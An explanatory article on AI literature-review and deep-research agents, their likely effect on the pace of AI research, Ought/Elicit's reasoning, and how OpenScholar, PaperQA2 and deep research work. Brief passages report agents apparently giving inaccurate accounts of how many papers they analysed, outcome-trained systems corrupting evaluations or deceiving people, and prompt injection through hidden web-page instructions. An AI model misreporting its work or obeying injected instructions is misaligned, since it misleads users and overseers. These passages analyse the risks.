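# AI literature-review and deep-research agents as accelerants of AI research

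## How AI research is done and what it means to speed it up

Deep-research agents are language-model systems that plan a search, read many sources over many steps and write a cited report. They are one kind of tool for literature synthesis, which means combining the findings of many papers to answer a question. Related tools also propose research ideas. All of these tools are meant to help people understand more than they have time to read. Machine-learning researchers have as much to read as anyone, so the tools may speed up AI development, possibly some parts more than others. Whether they do depends on how AI researchers spend their time and which of their tasks get faster.

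The work in question is usually called AI research and development, or AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security. The wider definition is more useful here because part of the question is which kind of research benefits more from these agents.

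### One project from start to finish

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers for the research organisation Epoch AI. They described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. A recent project at the Chinese company MiniMax illustrates one pass through this loop.

Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one and draws on those that matter most. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. At a million tokens, which an AI agent can reach when working through a large body of code, the amount of computation becomes prohibitive. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce it by having the model use only a small part of the earlier text.

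Many people had tried this before, so the project required a lot of reading. Some earlier designs replace attention with operations that need less computation in part of the model. Others limit each token to a fixed window of recent text. The most similar designs train the model to select which earlier text to use. DeepSeek's version scores earlier tokens one at a time, and all the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation) share a single selection. MoBA selects among very large blocks of text. Lai and colleagues saw an opportunity for a design that selects blocks, which suits the hardware, but lets each group of heads make its own selection. Seeing that opportunity required detailed knowledge of the earlier designs.

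They hypothesized that a small scoring component could divide the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, pick the 16 most relevant and ignore the rest, with little or no loss of quality. Each token would then attend to at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 earlier tokens, however long the text. The scoring still has to cover all the earlier text, but it takes far less arithmetic than full attention.

AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that are fast at large, regular batches of arithmetic but slow at the scattered lookups that sparse selection produces. The team then wrote its own GPU routines to get around this. The program takes each block and gathers all the tokens that selected it, instead of taking each token and fetching the blocks it needs. A custom routine for picking the top 16 blocks ran between four and five times as fast as the standard one in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning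 library.

Researchers usually test such ideas at modest scale first. They run ablations, experiments that remove or alter one component to see what changes. Lai and colleagues ran them on the block size, the training schedule and several other choices. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another Chinese model, describes similar tests. Its developers took a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and continued its training on 190 billion tokens with each of several kinds of attention that need less computation. All of them made the model less accurate at retrieving details from long texts, by as much as 5.69 points on one test. The developers also ran a separate small trial of DeepSeek's method.

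MiniMax ran the large test last, training one model of 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens with full attention and another of the same size with the sparse version. In a third run, the team switched a partly trained full-attention model to sparse attention and trained it on another 400 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, each full run takes around 10²³ arithmetic operations, or several days on a thousand top-end chips. Companies that rent or own these chips could also use them to serve customers, so researchers have to compete for experiment compute, the computing power available for trying out research ideas.

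The analysis was encouraging. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the sparse model scored 67.2 and the full-attention model 67.0. The sparse model did slightly worse on a set of reasoning problems (66.6 against 67.7) and better at retrieval from texts of 32,000 tokens (77.5 against 75.0). With a million tokens of text, it reduced the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 28.4. Measured speed rose less, by 14.2 times for taking in a prompt and 7.6 times for producing text, because selecting and gathering blocks also takes time. MiniMax built the design into M3, a model it released. Lai and colleagues name the remaining weakness in long-text retrieval as a problem to work on next, which starts the research loop again.

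Little of this is quick. One of the researchers whom Owen interviewed had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention alone.

### Reading tools and coding agents

Research automation means using AI to carry out parts of this cycle. Chan and colleagues describe degrees of automation ranging from a researcher who asks a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything.

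Deep-research agents cover the early part of the cycle. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version with three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the full text of a page. A language model then writes a report from the collected pages. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the loop as planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, and names OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the products that search multiple sources and write reports. In the MiniMax project, such a tool could have collected the earlier attention designs and explained how they differ. An idea-generation tool would then propose an untried combination of them or rank several proposals by promise.

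Coding agents write and edit files, run programs, read the error messages and try again. They produce working software or finished experiments, whereas deep-research agents produce documents. Testing or timing the software is often enough to tell whether it is good. In the MiniMax project, coding agents would have worked on the GPU routines, the training runs and the charts. They do most of the automated work in AI labs today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude accounted for more than 80% of newly merged code as of May 2026, while people still choose the research directions. Participants in the July 2025 workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report also saw the most value in engineering tasks, especially coding.

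Literature-review tools and coding agents overlap. The same language models can drive both, and a coding agent can look up a paper in the middle of a task. But most published figures are about code, and the amount of code an agent writes is very weak evidence about what literature-review tools contribute.

### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. The MiniMax project falls in this category because it got about the same scores with much less computation. Safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect and limit harm from them.

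How much work counts as safety research depends on the definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a common view in the field that safety research is any work that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts published papers by subject, counts only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and it classifies general improvements in reliability separately. A method that makes a medical image classifier err less often would be safety research only under the first definition. The choice of definition alone can substantially change a comparison of how fast safety research and other AI research are growing.

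Both definitions classify research by its purpose, which can differ from its effects. The best-known example is a method for training models from human feedback. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had learned to predict the next token of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked alternative answers to the same prompts, and the team trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The team then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

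The method worked fairly well as safety research. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about a quarter less toxic text when prompted to be respectful, though they showed no significant improvement on bias. The method worked at least as well as capabilities research. People preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so on these prompts the method helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

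OpenAI's alignment team ran the project with the stated aim of making models act as their users intend. People in the field still argue over how the method affected the pace of AI development. Critics credit it with much of ChatGPT's commercial success, and so with the investment that followed. Defenders reply that companies would have adopted it eventually anyway, and that progress on the harder problems of alignment requires putting the simple solutions into practice first. A tool that helped Ouyang and colleagues read faster would have sped up both alignment and capabilities research.

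### Four meanings of speed-up

Someone who says that AI makes research three times faster might mean any of four very different things: that a task takes a third of the time, that a researcher gets three times as much done, that a laboratory makes discoveries at three times the rate, or that AI models improve three times as fast.

Time saved on a task is the easiest kind of speedup to measure, and it gives the highest estimates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with a coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time its staff spent. By this estimate, the work would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR's analyst regards these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain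 in productivity was substantially lower.

The figure is lower partly because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. In an example from a later note by METR (2026), an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four program changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for each program change but doesn't speed up the documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, a speed-up of 1.33. But if the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight changes, that work would have taken twelve hours without AI, which looks like a speed-up of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and changes, it has risen by a factor of 1.41.

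The time that AI appears to save can far exceed the value of the work it produces. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. A researcher who requests twenty literature reports in a week, but would never have written any of them by hand, appears to have saved months and may have learned very little.

Uplift is how many times more a researcher produces with AI tools than without them. It differs from the increase in any one product, such as code. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per person. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, uses that figure to reach a central estimate of about 2.5 times as much research output, because coding was only part of the job and some of the new code matters less than the old. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

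The pace of research, meaning the rate at which a whole laboratory finds better methods, depends on compute for experiments as well as on people. If the MiniMax team had written its code in a day, the large training runs would still have occupied the same chips for just as long. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a claim about one of Anthropic's models, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research roughly estimates that if everyone at a company did everything four times as fast with the same supply of chips, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Other assumptions that Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible give figures from about 1.5 to 2.6. A company can therefore report large gains for its staff and a modest one for its research, and both can be true. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position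 in August 2026 was that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

The pace of AI progress, finally, is how quickly models improve. Better methods and bigger training runs both improve models, but faster researchers don't directly make training runs bigger. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to methods and one-third to added computing power. On that split, the fourfold speed-up of staff would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

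## The objection that research assistants speed up AI itself

People who build literature-review assistants mostly want to improve reasoning, in science and elsewhere. AI developers can use them too, and the objection is that this makes dangerous AI systems arrive sooner. The argument depends on five premises, each of which requires different evidence.

1. AI researchers use these tools. Customer lists and AI companies' accounts of their own work bear on this. In September 2023, for instance, Elicit, which makes a literature-review assistant, named OpenAI among its users' employers.
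2. The tools relieve something that limits those researchers. The evidence here concerns how researchers spend their time and what holds up their projects.
3. The relief raises the pace of AI progress. That depends largely on how far extra research time can make up for scarce experiment compute. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools were speeding up research engineering at AI companies by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Reading tools may account for hardly any of that.
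4. Capabilities research gains more than safety research, or the earlier arrival of powerful AI is harmful in itself. Comparisons of the two kinds of researcher would test the first possibility, but they are scarce. One safety group, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, built a system to speed up its own research and found that it didn't help much with that, according to an October 2026 post carried by LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com*. The second possibility turns on whether governments and other institutions can prepare faster too.
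5. The harm outweighs the gain in public understanding. Evidence can only go so far here. Someone has to weigh hours saved for doctors, students and civil servants against a slightly earlier date for a technology that might be catastrophic, and people disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is.

All five have to hold, and because their effects multiply, several small effects combine into a smaller one. For example, if a tenth of AI researchers used a tool that saved each of them a tenth of their working time, the tool would free about one per cent of the field's research hours.

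### Differential technology development

The comparison between capabilities and safety research reflects a broader principle about the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, is addressed to governments, philanthropists and companies that fund or regulate research. Efforts at responsible innovation have mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, but some technologies reduce the risks of others, and some are safer substitutes for them. Governments set a precedent by pushing low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones. The working paper of the same title defines the principle as "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing".

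Applying the principle requires the ability to foresee roughly what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they consider the principle especially promising for synthetic biology and AI.

A literature-review assistant speeds up whatever its users are working on, but does not itself cause or prevent a catastrophe. Its effect on relative timing therefore depends on who uses it, which papers it can search and which kinds of question it handles well, and its builders control some of these factors.

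### Ought's reply

Ought was a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend. It built Elicit, which at the time found papers, summarized each abstract in a sentence and pulled out details such as the population studied. According to Ought's *Elicit*, a plan posted on the forum LessWrong, about 1,500 people a month were using the tool in April 2022. Before it had a literature-review feature, around 30% of researchers signing up named literature review as what they most needed help with.

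The nonprofit Ought argued for building such a tool on the grounds that it would relieve a bottleneck, so it could hardly deny that effect. Its web page about the tool, *Elicit*, describes well-reasoned research as the bottleneck for many important decisions and predicts that Elicit, if it succeeded, would make researchers "vastly more productive".

That April, Ought also summarized its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about catastrophic risks. A commenter asked whether Elicit might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. The commenter also worried that it could make careless or selfish organisations more competent, and doubted that Ought could control much of this once the product was public and easy to copy.

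Ought expected Elicit to reduce the overall risk by leading to more and better thinking about how to avoid catastrophe, and by shifting machine learning towards systems that are easier to align. It accepted that Elicit would also contribute something to capabilities. But it argued that Elicit could matter a lot for capabilities research only if it were extremely useful, in which case it should be extremely useful for safety research too.

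Ought also promised to prioritise supporting safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". It thought that, with this emphasis, Elicit was unlikely to help capabilities much compared with organisations pursuing them deliberately. It said it would monitor how people used Elicit and change its plans if the harms turned out to exceed the benefits.

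The argument from general usefulness is weak, because a tool can be excellent for one group of researchers and nearly useless for another. One user commented on Ought's plan that much alignment research appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which Elicit didn't seem to cover. The user found Elicit "far more useful for general ML/capabilities stuff than alignment" and had more or less given up on alignment searches after a few turned up nothing. This is only one person's experience, but Elicit's data source explains it. Ought confirmed in a public question session that August that Elicit searched an academic dataset from Semantic Scholar, where a machine-learning researcher would have found much of the relevant literature. Elicit also worked best on questions about how one thing affects another, which are a poor fit for conceptual safety research.

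Ought's own theory gave a further reason to expect unequal gains. Ought argued that AI improves most easily at tasks with quick, measurable results, and listed alignment research among the tasks where such results are hard or impossible to get. Capabilities researchers often have a number to improve, as the MiniMax team did when it compared test scores with and without sparse attention. AI tools are therefore likely to favour capabilities research unless somebody corrects for this. Ought intended to do so, which is a reason to judge Elicit by how well the correction worked.

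Comparing Elicit with organisations that pursue capabilities deliberately doesn't help much either. Elicit surely contributed less to capabilities than OpenAI did, but it could still have contributed more to capabilities than to safety, which was what the commenter had asked about.

Even if Elicit sped up both kinds of research by the same percentage, dangerous systems would arrive earlier, and legislatures, standards bodies and international negotiators would have less time to prepare. Ought's reply covers this only if better reasoning also speeds up those institutions. Ought hoped it would, and wanted careless people to use Elicit and notice more of the unintended consequences of their plans. The commenter remained uneasy because important actors rarely care enough even about risks that humanity can predict reasonably well, such as pandemics.

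### Process-based and outcome-based systems

The reply's claim about easier alignment rests on the distinction between process-based and outcome-based systems in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together so that the final result scores higher. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human examples, has a component that looks like a model of the world. But training tunes that component jointly with the others to win games, so it need not represent anything a person would recognize.

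In a process-based system, people break the task into steps that they understand and supervise each step. Ought gives the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person:

- make the question precise;
- search for candidate studies;
- check whether each study answers the question, whether it is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and how likely it is to be biased;
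- discard the studies that fail and combine the rest;
- if none survive, relax the question and search again.

The user trusts the answer because the steps make sense. Engineers had the same kind of reason to trust the plan for deploying the James Webb Space Telescope before anyone had seen it work.

Ought preferred such systems for two reasons. First, they can work on questions whose outcomes nobody can observe for decades, such as the long-term effects of a policy. Ought called this an advantage in "differential capabilities", meaning that AI would improve at careful reasoning relative to things like persuasion. Second, they have less opportunity to cheat. For a powerful system trained only to get good evaluations, corrupting the evaluation may be easier than doing the task well, and in the worst case that could mean deceiving people or seizing control. People may be able to avoid this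 if they understand what each part of the system does and why.

Readers of the essay objected on both counts. One argued that anyone running a process-based system will face strong pressure to train the whole system on its results, since that is almost always the quickest way to improve them. Another doubted that complicated systems of many understandable parts are easier to make safe, and thought it might be easier to predict how a model optimized for a known outcome would behave than how thousands of lines of human-written code would. Ought acknowledged the "bitter lesson" that end-to-end training had beaten structured systems in computer vision and language, but in 2022 it still considered it an open question which approach would win.

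The leading models have since been trained on outcomes instead. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Elicit's chief executive and co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller conceded that "all the models are outcome trained". He described an informal test in which his team told several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked afterwards how many papers they had analysed, the reply was that it wasn't 100. Stuhlmüller blamed training that rewards plausible results regardless of the steps behind them. The anecdote comes from a competitor of the companies that make those models, but it describes the kind of failure that Ought had worried about.

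Elicit now puts the supervision on top of the models. An outcome-trained model writes a short program in a language Elicit designed, with instructions such as "screen every paper, then extract data from each." Ordinary software runs the program, so paper 9,999 goes through the same steps as paper 5. Stuhlmüller thinks a workflow feature from Anthropic has similar properties.

This is a much smaller change than the shift in machine learning that Ought counted as a benefit. Even where it succeeds, it is partly a drawback, because an agent that reliably carries out a thousand steps is easier to check but also more capable, including when a capabilities researcher uses it.

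### A stronger answer

The best argument for building Elicit appears in Elicit's later investor update, *What's going on in AI?* (2026), and doesn't depend on equal usefulness or on process-based training winning out. Society can slow AI development and use the time to build institutions and plan, or it can keep the pace and use early AI systems to do both faster. Elicit regards these as partly interchangeable. If AI helps enough with planning and coordination relative to the risk it adds, the effect is much like that of a slowdown.

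Elicit also observes that AI deployment is generally most advanced at AI companies and lags elsewhere. Those companies can build their own research assistants, and OpenAI and Google already sell them. If Ought had refused to build Elicit, capabilities researchers would have lost very little, while a health ministry or a small policy institute might have had nothing comparable for some time. The commenter's remark that others could easily copy the product supports Ought's case, because it means abstaining would barely have delayed anyone.

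That reasoning reduces the benefit along with the harm. If OpenAI and Google were going to offer the public such tools anyway, Elicit's contribution to public understanding is also limited to what it does better or sooner and to the people it reaches that the others would have neglected. The people who matter most for this answer are those who make decisions about AI.

### Elicit as a company

Ought had told the commenter that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. In September 2023, however, it sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and most of the staff moved to the new company (Ought, 2023). An independent board of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an outside valuation. Ought kept a stake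 in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years.

Elicit raised $9 million that month from investors including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and reported that more than 200,000 researchers used it each month. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation and reported more than 400,000 monthly users.

Safety researchers can't have made up much of that growth. In 2022 Ought could link at least 8% of its users, about 120 people, to effective altruism or the rationality community, which produced much early AI safety work. Keeping that share among 400,000 users would require 32,000 such people. In October 2023, Elicit still listed support for technical alignment research among its contributions to safety, but as a narrow part of a programme that also covered AI policy and wiser behaviour in general.

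Most of the evidence about present users points to medicine. Stuhlmüller wrote in Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* (2025) that most people used Elicit for fairly traditional questions in biomedicine or pharmaceuticals. Jungwon Byun, the other co-founder, told The Cognitive Revolution that academics and individuals were the largest group, and the company also works with seven of the twenty largest life-science companies. Elicit also seeks machine-learning researchers as users. Its *AI for academic research* lists computer science and machine learning among the fields it serves, and its *AI for Scientific Research* offers software companies help with "algorithmic performance". None of these sources gives the share of users who work on AI. The monitoring that Ought promised in 2022 could supply that figure if Elicit published a breakdown by field.

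If medicine does dominate, Elicit has probably done little to speed up capabilities research and, by Ought's own reasoning that the two effects grow together, little for safety research either. These customers so far offer little support for the stronger answer. In its investor update, Elicit says that it has to start with problems that have good revenue potential, and that it found its best fit in health economics, where drug companies estimate how cost-effective their products are. It concedes that this field isn't the most central to managing the transition to advanced AI, and that much of the work is persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile.

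Elicit plans to expand later into policy and government. The update describing this plan also gives 2030 as a median estimate for when leading AI labs would rather lose all their human researchers than all their AI systems, which left Elicit about four years before that point.

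## How deep-research agents find, read and combine papers

OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two literature-review systems from 2024, mostly follow steps their developers set in advance. OpenAI's deep research uses a model that learned to browse by trial and error and chooses each step as it goes. Elicit now combines the two approaches by having a model write the sequence of steps for each job and ordinary software carry it out.

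Suppose a company is considering a project like MiniMax's, and one of its researchers asks which kinds of attention need less compute but still perform as well as full attention in large models. A good answer could spare the company some expensive training runs.

### Finding the passages

The question itself is a poor search query because few papers share its wording. A language model can split it into narrower searches, perhaps one on sparse attention, one on sliding windows and one on retrieval from long texts.

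Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built one such system, *OpenScholar*, and released its code, models and data. It draws on 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of 250 words, each with the paper's title attached. The system searches in three ways. For the keyword search, a language model turns the question into search terms, sends them to the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and takes the ten most cited papers for each term. A web search of academic sites adds up to ten more results. Keyword searches miss synonyms, however. For example, a paper about "block selection" may never use the word "sparse".

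The remaining search uses embeddings to get around this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A small neural network, trained to give similar lists to texts about the same thing, computes an embedding for every passage and for the question. The system then looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The passage embeddings don't depend on the question, so the developers can compute all 234 million once and store them. For each new question, the system only has to compute one embedding and run a fast search for the closest passages, of which OpenScholar keeps the nearest 100.

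To be this fast, the network has to compress each passage before anyone asks a question about it, which loses a lot of information. A passage reporting that sparse attention matches full attention and one reporting that it doesn't are about the same subject, so their compressed versions may end up close together.

OpenScholar therefore re-ranks the passages it has found with a second network, which reads the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. This network can pick up on details that matter to the particular question, but it has to run separately for every pair. That is practical for the hundred to a thousand passages left at this stage, but not for 234 million. Asai and colleagues trained the network on labels from a larger language model, which rated passages from 1 to 5 for relevance to made-up questions. They counted 4 and 5 as relevant and 1 and 2 as irrelevant,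 and discarded the 3s.

After re-ranking, OpenScholar allows at most three passages from any one paper and gives some extra weight to papers with many citations. For questions that require several papers, the top ten passages go to the model that writes the answer. These passages total about 2,500 words, selected from 45 million papers, and a mistake in selection is hard to correct later.

Citation counts are a sensible guard against obscure and unreliable work, but they do some harm for the attention question because the most relevant designs are also the newest and have had little time to collect citations. The collection also lacks the newest papers. Its latest version ends in October 2024, and the version Asai and colleagues used for most of their tests ends in January 2023. MiniMax's paper and the GLM-5 report date from 2026, so OpenScholar could have found them only through its live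 searches.

Some tools also follow citations, looking up the papers that a relevant paper cites and the later ones that cite it. MiniMax's paper would lead to DeepSeek's design and to MoBA regardless of the words those papers use. The later papers matter more for checking whether a result is still supported, since a failed attempt to repeat it can only appear in a later paper. OpenScholar relies on searches alone.

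### Extracting the claims

PaperQA2 has a language model summarize the passages before it writes an answer. Elicit's workflows can pull the same details out of every paper, which helps when results conflict. For the attention question, the details from two of the sources described earlier would look like this:

| | MiniMax's paper | GLM-5 report |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 109 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
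| Training with cheaper attention | 3 trillion tokens, from the start | 190 billion tokens, added to an existing model |
| Kinds of attention | one design that selects blocks | several designs |
| Retrieval from long texts | 77.5, against 75.0 with full attention | worse for every design, by up to 5.69 points |

An agent that read only the last row could write that more efficient attention preserves retrieval or that it damages retrieval, and could support either claim with an accurate citation. The other rows show why the results needn't conflict. Larger models may be less affected, or a model may have to be trained with sparse attention from the start. MiniMax's design may also be better than the ones GLM-5's developers tried. The two teams used different tests, so the difference between their scores would be meaningless.

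Machine-learning papers often make comparisons in which each team picks its own baseline, training data and test. An agent can help a lot by listing these differences, but deciding which of them explains a result usually takes another experiment.

### Drafting and checking

OpenScholar's writing model produces a draft with a citation marker for each supporting passage. It then writes up to three sentences criticizing the draft, for example for covering only one type of task. If something is missing, it also writes a new search query, which the system runs before the model revises the draft.

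Asai and colleagues had the model that wrote the drafts compare its first and final versions. It usually rated the final version better, but it rated the first better about 20% of the time because revision had made the text repetitive or over-edited.

The last step is to check the citations. The model checks the answer for scientific claims that need support, and if a claim has no adequate citation, it attaches a retrieved passage that supports it. This check is fairly lenient, because the model looks for evidence only after writing the claim and chooses only from passages the search has already found.

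A sentence can also pass the check and still mislead. Papers usually summarize earlier work in their introductions, so a 250-word block may contain such a summary instead of an experiment. If ten papers repeat one test's finding that a certain design works at scale, an agent may find ten accurate citations for a single result.

Negative results are even harder to find, because many never reach a paper. A team that tries a new kind of attention, sees the scores drop and moves on has little reason to write it up. The comparison in the GLM-5 report is an exception, but it sits inside a long document about something else, so a tool that searched only abstracts could easily miss it. The leading companies also keep much of their work unpublished, out of reach of any literature search. These gaps all bias answers to "what has held up at larger scale" towards too much optimism about published methods.

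### Agents that learn to browse

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT in February 2025. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model on browsing tasks that came with either a known answer or a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The model searched, clicked, scrolled, read files and ran Python code before answering. A second model graded each answer, and reinforcement learning made the kinds of browsing that earned good grades more common.

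OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that works on a report for 5 to 30 minutes, backtracking and changing course in response to what it finds. Developers don't have to write a rule for when it should search again. On the attention question, it might read that a design lost accuracy, look for a later paper that fixed the problem, and check whether anyone had tried the fix in a bigger model. OpenScholar can do a little of this through its self-criticism, but only a few times and in a set order.

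*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, describes three other versions of the idea. WebThinker alternates between reasoning, searching and drafting, so a half-written paragraph can prompt a new search. DeepResearcher was trained with reinforcement learning on the live web. TTD-DR starts with a rough draft of the whole report and repeatedly searches for material to improve it. The survey groups these systems together because they work on the open web, whereas OpenScholar draws mainly on a fixed collection.

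Giving an agent more freedom makes its process harder to check. With OpenScholar, a user who notices a missing paper can find out whether it was lost in the search, the re-ranking or the writing. A browsing agent logs its actions, but its design doesn't guarantee that it treats the hundredth paper like the first. This complaint motivated Elicit's informal test on 100 toxicology papers. Training on graded answers also teaches the agent whatever the grader rewards, and if the grader can't distinguish a well-tuned baseline from a poor one, the agent gets no credit for doing so.

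At launch, OpenAI said that deep research sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. The last weakness matters for AI research because many questions about machine learning at scale have no known answer. A test on social stereotypes in the system card illustrates the problem. The model got 95% of the questions right when they had a clear answer, but only 63% when they were ambiguous and the right answer was often "unknown".

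Reading the open web is also a security risk, because a page can contain hidden instructions to the agent. Before OpenAI added protections, such attacks succeeded in up to 4% of its text tests and up to 18.5% of its image tests. Afterwards almost all failed, though OpenAI expected real attackers to be more inventive.

Later updates addressed some of the original complaints. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict searches to sites they trust and to connect deep research to other applications. The connections could matter more for AI companies, because an agent with access to a company's own experiment records could search the failed runs that outsiders never see. This would reduce the bias towards published successes, but only for that company.

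### Comparisons with human experts

OpenScholar's developers also built ScholarQABench, a test with 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Most of the questions have no reference answer and so test only citations. For 100 computer-science questions, experts listed the ingredients a correct answer should contain, an average of 4.4 per question. A language model then graded the answers, basing 60% of the score on these ingredients and the rest on general qualities such as length, expertise and use of citations.

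The test scores citations in two ways. Recall is the share of statements needing support that have it, and precision is the share of citations that are relevant and necessary. The combined figure, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Precision of 60% and recall of 40%, for instance, give an F1 of 48%. On the computer-science questions, the results were as follows:

| System | Score for content | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
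|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4o with the full OpenScholar pipeline | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| OpenScholar's own small model | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30 to $2.30 |

When GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, worked alone, it had to cite from memory, and 78% to 90% of its citations were to papers that don't exist. Retrieval solved most of that problem and raised the content score by 7.4 points, and the rest of the pipeline added another 5.3 points. But the best citation scores in this comparison were below 50%, so readers would still have needed to check many of the citations.

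The lead over PaperQA2 is less certain than it looks. PaperQA2 did as well on citations, and Asai and colleagues had to run it without the paywalled papers that its own developers could use. The grading is also somewhat subjective. When two experts wrote separate lists of ingredients for the same ten questions, the scores correlated at 0.79, but only at about 0.6 when the general qualities were excluded.

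ScholarQABench includes one set of questions drawn only from AI and machine-learning papers, and the results on it are mixed. Each of its 1,375 questions concerns details of a single paper, and the score measures how closely an answer's wording overlaps with an expert's. GPT-4o scored 21.2 from memory and 18.7 with the OpenScholar pipeline. OpenScholar's small model scored 23.0, against 14.3 for the model it was based on. The measure is crude, because a correct answer in different words scores badly. Still, these results give little reason to think that retrieval made a strong model much more accurate about machine learning.

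For the comparison with people, doctoral students and more senior scientists answered another 108 questions without language models, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. Sixteen scientists then compared the human and model answers, and preferred the model's answer 70% of the time for GPT-4o with OpenScholar, 51% for OpenScholar's small model, and 31% for GPT-4o alone.

Much of OpenScholar's advantage came from covering more material. The experts' answers averaged 424 words, while those of the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. Longer answers are often better, but they take longer to read, and someone who needed one fact might have preferred the expert's. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the journal's press release from Nature Asia (2026), the researchers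 think language models can't fully automate literature synthesis.

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), the PaperQA2 paper, makes a bolder claim in its title. Its evaluation partly concerned contradictions in the literature. Human raters judged whether a claim and passages from papers contradicted each other. They were instructed to ignore whether either was true and to use only the text supplied. An agent that does well at this could be very useful for the attention question because it would detect that MiniMax's paper and the GLM-5 report seem to disagree, though that alone would not show which one to believe.

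### Benchmarks of 2026

Both comparisons with experts involved models that are now long out of date. Newer benchmarks test full reports, and mostly on general subjects.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* lists three requirements for a report: the evidence has to support its statements, its sources have to fit together consistently, and it has to cover what the user asked for. A report has to meet all three. For example, an agent can avoid errors by writing very little, but its report will then cover too little of the request.

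Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed *DRBench Pro* to measure coverage. They used Wikipedia to build trees of connected knowledge, then turned parts of the trees into research questions and each connection into a checklist item. Agents see only the question. The benchmark has 144 questions in 24 fields and 44,102 checklist items, about 306 per question.

Each report gets a breadth score for how many of the main lines of research it covers and a depth score for how far it follows them. For the attention question, a broad report would mention sparse, windowed and other designs, and a deep one would explain how each design selects text and what drawbacks that has. The overall score is the geometric mean, the square root of breadth times depth, which penalizes an agent for neglecting either. An agent with 80% breadth and 40% depth gets about 57%, compared with 60% under an ordinary average.

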